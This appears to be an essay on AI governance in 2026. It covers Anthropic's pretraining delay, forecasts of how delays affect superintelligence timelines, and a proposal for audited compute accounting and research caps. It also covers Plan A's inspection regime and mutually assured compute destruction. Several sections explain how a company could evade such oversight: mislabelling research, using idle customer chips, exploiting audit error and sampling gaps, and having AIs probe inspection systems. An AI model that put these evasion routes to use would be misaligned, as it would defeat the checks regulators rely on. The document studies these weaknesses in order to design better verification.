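*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from the group's simulation of AI progress, which gives a wide range of results. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

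The main reason the delay's effect is so small is probably that research continues. Researchers can keep looking for better algorithms and data in December and use what they find in the run that starts in January. By then Anthropic will also have more chips. The January run should therefore produce a better model than a November run would have, which recovers much of the lost time. Epoch AI's finding that experiments take more compute than final training runs also suggests that delaying a run slows research much less than cutting all research compute would.

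The AI Futures Project expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic maintains it throughout the takeoff. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest takeoff model to estimate the wait's effect on when superintelligence, which comes later, arrives. The table also gives results for the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require.

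| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

Gould and Bostock explain that a wait slows research only a little because researchers continue with the previous model, which is nearly as good. If each new model speeds up research by 30%, then in 14 days with the old model, researchers do what would have taken just under 11 days with the new one, so they lose a little more than three days. After ten generations they are about a month behind.

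Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. But Anthropic's promise covers only models that advance "the frontier of capabilities", so a company that improved its model in many small steps could argue that none of them counted.

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needed to stop. After the November essay, he thought 85 would have been a better number than 50.

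Anthropic is also slowing down from a fast pace of development. ABC News reported that METR, which reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR believed that help from AI explained much of the increase.

Amodei nevertheless calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the estimate of two or three days. If Anthropic leads a rival by three months and slows down alone, a six-week delay could use up almost half of that lead, even if it barely changes when dangerous AI arrives.

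### What the filing told investors

Five weeks before the announcement, Anthropic's share-sale filing had given investors a different impression. Mowshowitz read it as meaning that the company would accept outside evaluators even if other companies did not, but would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. The filing also described using AI to improve AI as necessary to keep up with rivals. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

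Still, the filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It also tells shareholders that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance their financial interests against its purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally has the power to elect most of the directors. Anthropic therefore has more legal room than an ordinary company to accept a commercial loss for the sake of safety.

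Reluctance to slow down alone is common in the industry. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' July letter, stated that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

A company can also have a reason other than money to keep building AI, which one commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated with rough odds. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60% when a rival does, then Anthropic makes things worse by stopping and letting the rival win. This argument depends on Anthropic actually being more careful than its rivals, and every company in the race can believe that about itself.

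### Whether slowing down pays

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it asked everyone to slow down. An agreement that slowed all companies equally could help preserve its lead. Anthropic could also earn more from each model before it had to pay for the next one, and use some of its scarce chips for customers instead of training. Karpf asks whether an industry with so much to gain should set its own pace at all, an objection that does not depend on doubting Amodei's sincerity.

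Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on November 30, to $106.45, so investors did not treat the delay as bad news. This is weak evidence that slowing down is profitable, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and their price may have risen for other reasons. Investors may also have liked the idea of a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals.

Amodei sees another commercial benefit, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He reports that the companies then become much more interested in those practices. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. A reputation for caution can help a company hire, which matters when rivals want the same few researchers.

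Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this a good dynamic but doubts that it justifies being in the lead, because a leading company also pushes its rivals to build stronger AI faster, and a company could set a good example from second place. He adds that some job candidates may praise a safety practice mainly because they think it will get them hired at Anthropic.

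The opposing argument is that customers leave when a company's models fall behind. Most of Anthropic's customers pay only for what they use, but it must pay for its reserved chips for years. Rojas notes that business customers plan around new releases, and that OpenAI and Google kept updating their models.

Evidence from the third quarter of 2026 partly supports this. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter but grew by less than 50% in the third. Mowshowitz connects the slowdown with a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to others. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But he also mentions a possible summer lull and complaints about how Anthropic retains data. The chip shortage may also have held back sales, so model quality probably explains only part of the slowdown.

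Each argument applies to a different kind of slowdown. A market leader can gain when everyone slows down together, and it can probably withstand a short delay of its own just after releasing new models. But it would lose customers if it delayed for a long time and its rivals did not. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that this sometimes happens, but says that at other times Anthropic does not do the right thing, or does it only because it has no choice.

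### A voluntary delay and a legal cap

Anthropic postponed a pretraining run without interrupting service to anyone, at least in the first days after the announcement. This supports the claim that a government could restrict the development of new models without disrupting service to current customers. The delay is not evidence about the effects of a broad inference cap, because Anthropic did not reduce its total inference. Its 14-day wait comes closest to a research cap, but the wait limits which model the research agents can use rather than how many chips they run on.

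Anthropic also chose the timing and length of its delay, continued its smaller experiments and can end the delay when it is satisfied. A regulator would probably set a more burdensome limit, and companies might then relabel research or go to court, which Anthropic had no reason to do. In one respect, though, a law might harm a company less than the delay harmed Anthropic, because the delay let rivals catch up by several weeks and a law that covered all of them would not.

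The delay is also weak evidence of whether Anthropic would support a cap. Amodei would rather let the government block the training or use of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland thinks a cap on research compute is more promising.

Anthropic could fairly easily show outsiders how it used the compute freed by the postponed run. It could repeat its July measurement of safety compute for a week in December and add the shares that went to customers and reinforcement learning.

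## Whether customer capacity can be turned to research

An AI company can move much of the computing power that serves its customers to research, and under a strict research cap, moving even a little matters. If a capped company uses 51% of its compute for customers and 20% for capabilities research, moving a tenth of the customer compute gives the researchers about 26% more. In a company without a cap, moving the same share might give them only 3% more. Research would speed up by a smaller percentage than its compute grows, since the available estimates suggest that doubling the compute makes research only about 40% to 70% faster.

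In a November 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean suggest a way to track shifts of compute from customers to research. They want AI companies to publish audited accounts of their compute use, and then to cut capabilities research, for example to 15% of their total compute. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

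### What a company would have to publish

In Larsen and Dean's design, a company would first log every job that runs on its chips, recording the chip-hours, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. An entry for a research job also points to its code and data, and to any agents or further jobs it started, so that an auditor can trace one job to the next. An entry for customer inference gives the model, the amount of text and whether the output later goes into training. It also includes the conversation, unless the company has agreed with the customer to keep no record. That exception protects business secrets, but it leaves auditors with less evidence about what those customers did.

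The company would then convert all chip-hours to a common unit and use AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Work counts as capabilities research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. The table gives Larsen and Dean's two examples, which are not measurements of any company.

| Use of compute | No slowdown | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
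| Customer use that also feeds training | 2% | about 1% |
| Models that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

Only part of the compute taken from research goes to serving customers. Some goes to monitoring, which in both examples uses about a fifth as much compute as serving customers and so grows with it, and some also goes to other research.

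The company might publish these numbers every two weeks, with its methods, its estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects it had classified as harmless to the slowdown, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. A project that used a tenth of the compute of all projects classified this way would have a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 30 draws. One that used a hundredth would have a 26% chance, so the sample is much better at exposing one large mislabelled project than many small ones.

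Larsen and Dean would start by putting the numbers in the safety framework that companies must publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. They would later like the numbers included in financial disclosures, where a false statement can be very expensive. A chief executive who is liable for a number has a strong reason to check that it is true, though executives could still lie and employees could still hide things from them.

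### When customers' conversations become training data

Some inference both serves a customer and improves the next model. When a customer's coding agent fixes a bug and the program then passes its tests, the record contains a problem, an attempt and a result. AI companies use a lot of compute to create such records for reinforcement learning. If a company trains on the customer's record instead, the customer has paid for part of the company's research.

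Larsen and Dean therefore count customer use toward capabilities research if the company trains on it or a paraphrase of it. This raises research from 64% to 66% of compute in their first example, and from 19% to 20% in the second. The company in the second example must have become much more selective, since it trains on about a fiftieth of customer use, down from about a tenth. If it had kept training on a tenth while customers' share of compute grew to 51%, that alone would have taken up about 5 of the 20 percentage points for research.

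The AI Futures Project's August proposal is blunter and would ban both training on customer data and buying AI-generated data. Without the second ban, another firm could run a developer's models, grade the output and sell it back to the developer.

A ban is easier to check than a percentage, because a single violation is enough to prove a breach. But a ban would also stop companies from learning where their products fail, even though many customers want them to learn this. It could also be hard to apply to suppliers, since a firm that sells exam questions written by people may well use a chatbot to edit them. Counting the use instead, as in the November version, avoids some of these problems but may understate how much the use helps research, because a customer's record can be worth more than the compute that produced it. The customer supplied a real problem and often a judgement of the answer.

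### Why a tighter cap makes small moves matter more

Let s be the share of compute that serves customers, r the share for capabilities research, and f the fraction of customers' compute that the company moves to research. Research then has r + fs instead of r, so its compute is multiplied by

1 + f × s / r

The three rows below are illustrative. The first two use Larsen and Dean's examples and treat customer use as research when it feeds training. The third uses the shares in the August 70/25/5 rule.

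| Example | Customers (s) | Research (r) | Extra research compute from moving a tenth | Customer compute needed to double research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 19% | 66% | 3% | more than there is |
| After the cut | 51% | 20% | 26% | 39% |
| 70/25/5 rule | 70% | 5% | 140% | 7% |

A research cap increases the proportional effect of diverting customers' compute to research, because the company starts with less research compute and has more customer compute to divert. A strict cap would still leave less research than a loose one. After moving a tenth of customers' compute, the three companies would use 68%, 25% and 12% of their compute for research, with the lowest share under the strictest cap. But the regulator would get a much weaker limit on research than it had been promised.

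The cap also makes cheating more tempting. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, moving another percentage point of compute to research makes research 0.8% faster at a company that already uses 66% for research, 2.5% faster at one that uses 20%, and 9.5% faster at one that uses 5%. The lost sales are about the same in each case.

### How much faster research would go

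A lab usually runs its most promising experiments first, so extra chips go to weaker ideas. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and more chips don't shorten that wait. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast, close to the square root of 3.5, if the two labs' AI were equally good.

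Other estimates give compute a larger role. Forethought cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. In a simulation with the AI Futures Model, a company with a tenth of its research compute takes about six times as long, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. Progress slows tenfold at first, then partly recovers because software keeps improving and makes each remaining chip more useful.

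If speed is proportional to compute raised to some power, Parrack's numbers imply a power of about 0.5 and the AI Futures Project's about 0.7. These are the speeds after moving a tenth of customers' compute:

| Example | Research compute | Speed with a power of 0.5 | Speed with a power of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | +3% | +1% | +2% |
| After the cut | +26% | +12% | +17% |
| 70/25/5 rule | +140% | +55% | +85% |

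The same powers give a rough check on the claim that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Cutting research from 66% to 15% of compute would slow the explosion by a factor of 2.1 to 2.8. That adds a year if it would otherwise take about seven to eleven months, which is fast but in line with the group's other forecasts.

Suppose customers had 55% of compute under that cap and the company secretly moved a tenth of it to research for the whole period. The delay would shrink from twelve months to between eight and nine, so most of the slowdown would remain.

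These calculations assume that the extra compute can do everything research needs. If it can only run research agents, the gain is probably smaller, since a lab may already have more ideas than it can test. Forethought considers limited compute the best objection to a software intelligence explosion. If that objection is right, a regulator should worry more about customers' chips running experiments than about the same chips running agents.

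### What eases a move and what hinders it

Research agents run on the same chips as customers' requests, and often use the same models. A company can stop sending customers' requests to a group of chips and run its own agents there instead, or the practice attempts that models make during reinforcement learning. This needs no new hardware, and a company that already runs both customer and research work has the software for it.

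Demand also varies over the day. A company that sells coding agents needs enough chips for the busiest working hours, and some of them are mostly idle at night. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it assigns 50 of its 100 units to customers, who keep them 60% busy on average. The idle capacity averages 20 units, as much as the whole research allocation in the second example. A cap that counted the chips assigned to each purpose would miss research done on customer chips in the quiet hours. Larsen and Dean count the hours chips spend on each kind of work, which would include that research as long as the log is complete.

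Quiet hours, when customers leave some chips idle, may become rarer. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply it. AI companies also already sell discounted batch jobs that can wait until chips are free. With enough of these jobs to fill the quiet hours, a company would have to turn away paid work to make room for research at any time of day.

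Some rules would give companies a legitimate reason to keep their capacity flexible. Lifland describes conditional slowdowns, which apply only while some measure of risk or capability is too high, so a company might be slowing down one week and not the next. A company that expected this would avoid committing chips to customers irreversibly.

The main obstacle to turning customer capacity to research is probably the lost revenue, which was more than $5 for each dollar of compute at Anthropic's average rate in early 2026. Contracts are a further obstacle where a customer has paid for reserved capacity or a guaranteed speed, because the company may owe refunds if it falls short. They restrict the company less with subscribers and free users. A company can easily change what a subscription includes, as Anthropic did with its weekly limits in August 2025.

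Specialised hardware makes it much harder to switch customer capacity to some kinds of research than to others. A data center built only for inference may lack the fast connections between chips that training needs. Without them, it would be poorly suited to training a frontier model or running a large experiment, but it could still run research agents well. Companies also use chips from several makers, and moving a job from Nvidia's chips to Google's or Amazon's can require new software.

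Cloud companies run another part of the capacity, and the developer may be unable to switch those chips to its own research. If the developer couldn't switch 40% of customers' compute in the second example, moving a tenth of the rest would add 15% to research instead of 26%. But a cloud company can have its own AI lab. Google could move chips from serving its cloud customers to research on Gemini, so an audit that covered only the developer's own chips would miss part of the reserve.

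### What an error of 6% allows

Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method is strong enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown gives companies much more reason to misreport. They estimate that, with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even against a company trying hard to mislead them. This estimate is untested, because no company has yet tried the system.

The effect of the 6% error depends heavily on what the 6% is a share of. If an auditor can misclassify 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reports using 15% for research might actually use 21%. That is 40% more research compute, and would make research 18% to 27% faster. If the error is 6% of the research figure, 15% might actually be 15.9%, which would make little difference.

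On the first reading, a regulator that wants to be sure a company uses no more than 15% has to set the cap at 9%. A cap of 5% becomes very hard to verify, because a company that reports 5% might be using 11%. Publishing every two weeks helps with honest mistakes, which partly cancel out over time, but not with deliberate misreporting, which always goes in the same direction.

Lifland explains that an auditor has to confirm both that the jobs on the chips it can see match the company's account and that there are no other chips. A nine-month wait before companies use new models for research would also need both checks.

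There may be little time to build such a system. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This is the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They changed their forecasts partly because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. By this forecast, a cap that waited a year for better auditing would begin at about the same time as the milestone it was meant to delay.

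### If an agreement collapses

A company that wants to break a rule can divert only a little compute to research while the rule holds, but once the rule ends it can move as much as its customers and contracts allow. The company in the second example could raise research from 20% of compute back to 66%, a 3.3-fold increase, and its research would go about 1.8 to 2.3 times as fast. Under the 70/25/5 rule, research would rise from 5% of compute to 66% and go 3.6 to 6.1 times as fast.

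This would only restore the share that research had before the slowdown. The added danger comes from the chips that companies bought during the slowdown. Suppose it lasts a year and a company's compute grows fourfold, as Anthropic's spending recently has. From any given level of capability, the company's research would then go 2 to 2.6 times as fast as if the company had reached that level a year earlier. A takeoff that would have lasted twelve months would last between four and a half and six. The world would have an extra year while AI is weaker, but six to seven and a half fewer months during the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous.

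The AI Futures Project worries more about this "dry tinder" in an international agreement than in an American law, because an agreement could last much longer. Its *AI 2040* describes Plan A, the agreement the group would like to see, in a year-by-year story. In the story, the US and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and the world delays it until 2040 while AI companies publish all their research.

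Under Plan A the stock of chips keeps growing, because the group thinks larger models with readable reasoning are safer than smaller, more opaque ones. Forethought calculates how this growth would affect the speed of an intelligence explosion. Total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an explosion five times as fast, one that begins in 2033 would be 25 times as fast, and one that begins in 2040 about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have lasted a year would instead last two weeks if it began in 2033 and about a day if it began in 2040.

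### Chips that can serve customers but not train models

Plan A would first bring nearly all chips under joint inspection by the US and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, the two countries would control new chips at the few factories that can make them, trace about 98.5% of existing chips through customer records and other evidence, and move them to data centers that both sides can inspect. The group behind the plan says the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, which is one reason the plan can't last forever.

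Inspectors could make the hardware at these sites suitable only for inference. An AI data center usually has a very fast network, which the machines use to exchange updates during training, and a slower one that carries prompts and answers. The plan would remove the fast network and limit the speed of the slower one. At 10 megabytes a second, which may be enough for a rack of machines that answers in text, sending one complete update for a model with a trillion parameters would take about 28 hours. Ordinary training may produce an update about every ten seconds.

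Such a limit would be too low for models that produce video, so customers might lose some services. Researchers are also working on training methods that need far less communication, which could make the limit less effective over time.

Inference-only hardware would only partly enforce a research cap. It would keep customers' chips from training new models and running many of the larger experiments, but not from running research agents. Plan A would also check what the chips run, for example by allowing only approved models, recording what goes into and out of each rack, and repeating a sample of the work on a separate computer to see whether the results match. This would confirm which model ran, but somebody would still have to judge whether it had been helping a customer or doing AI research.

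The verification equipment isn't available yet, and Astral Codex Ten expects it to take one to two years. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) thinks that if governments agreed to halt training now, they would probably have to switch off their data centers and use inspectors and satellites to catch cheating until better tools were ready. Customers have a direct interest in verification research because it could determine whether a treaty interrupts their service.

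### Mutual destruction of compute

Hardware limits work only while inspectors can enforce them. A government that left the agreement could restore the fast networks and use all of its chips for research. Plan A addresses this risk with a threat that the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction.

Under the arrangement Forethought describes, the US would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other side. If China found that the US was cheating, it would stop the messages and bomb the data centers, and the US could do the same to China.

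This would deter cheating only if the other side noticed and acted within days, since the explosion could be over that quickly. Forethought doubts this is possible, especially if the cheater has millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the inspection system. The cheater could also copy its models elsewhere before it lost its data centers.

Forethought's greatest doubt is whether a government would carry out the threat. The plan requires the injured side to attack even though it knows it will then lose its own data centers, whereas nuclear deterrence works because each side refrains from attacking for fear of retaliation. The injured side would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which could be most of the physical economy by the 2030s, or the cheater would soon rebuild. The companies that got export controls on chips withdrawn would have far more to lose from such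 an attack than from those controls.

China would have a further reason to hesitate before carrying out the threat. Under the plan, it would have more than half as much compute as the US in 2040. But the threat doesn't cover some older chips that each country would keep in storage, and the US would have ten times as many of those as China. Carrying out the threat would turn China's disadvantage of about two to one into one of ten to one.

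Forethought suggests that very reliable AI systems could decide on the attack without waiting for a president. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

The paper leans toward a different plan, which would freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. If that went badly, governments could still add chips, whereas destroying chips that millions of people had come to depend on would be very hard. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and AI that reasons in ways people can't read may be harder to control. The plan would also limit service to customers, because a fixed stock of chips can serve more of them only if the models become more efficient.

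How much it matters that customer chips could be turned to research depends on how dangerous AI is without any agreement. Forethought points out that if an ordinary intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one can hardly be worse. If the risk is 10%, and a lack of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion altogether, a large stock of chips could create a new danger.

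### The reserve as a reason to slow down

Parrack, who also writes for Forethought, argues that the US's large stock of compute is one reason it could slow down without falling behind China. He considers its ninefold compute advantage over China more important than its research lead of a few months. With a fraction of its chips, the US could match or double China's research compute, leaving the rest for safety, security and customers.

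Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and uses half of it for research. The US, with 9 units, could match that half-unit and have 8.5 left. China would have 0.5 left, so the US could run 17 times as much AI in its economy and armed forces. Parrack thinks this would be enough to put several AI defenders against every AI attacker and still outnumber China's AI everywhere else.

He adds that slowing down may cause less delay than it seems to. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that. Slowing down also gives a company more time to protect its models from theft, which could quickly erase its lead.

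Parrack's hope and the fear of dry tinder both depend on a country being able to move compute back to research. They differ mainly in who might do so and when. Parrack has in mind a slowdown that the US chooses and can end if China comes close. In Plan A, the compute that could be moved back builds up for years in many countries, any of which might be the first to move it. A country that slows down alone therefore wants its own compute to be easy to move back, while the parties to a treaty want this to be as hard as possible for each other. Converting American chips so that they can only run inference would make a treaty safer, but it would weaken the American position if there were no treaty.

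Parrack also considers the objection that China could pool its chips in one project while American companies remain rivals. If five equal companies shared the 9 American units, each would have 1.8. This overstates their share, because much American compute serves other purposes. Under a 15% cap, each company would have 0.27 units for research, compared with 0.5 in the Chinese project. To match it, each would have to raise research from 15% of its compute to 28%. If customers were using 51% and the whole increase came from their share, they would lose about a quarter of their service.
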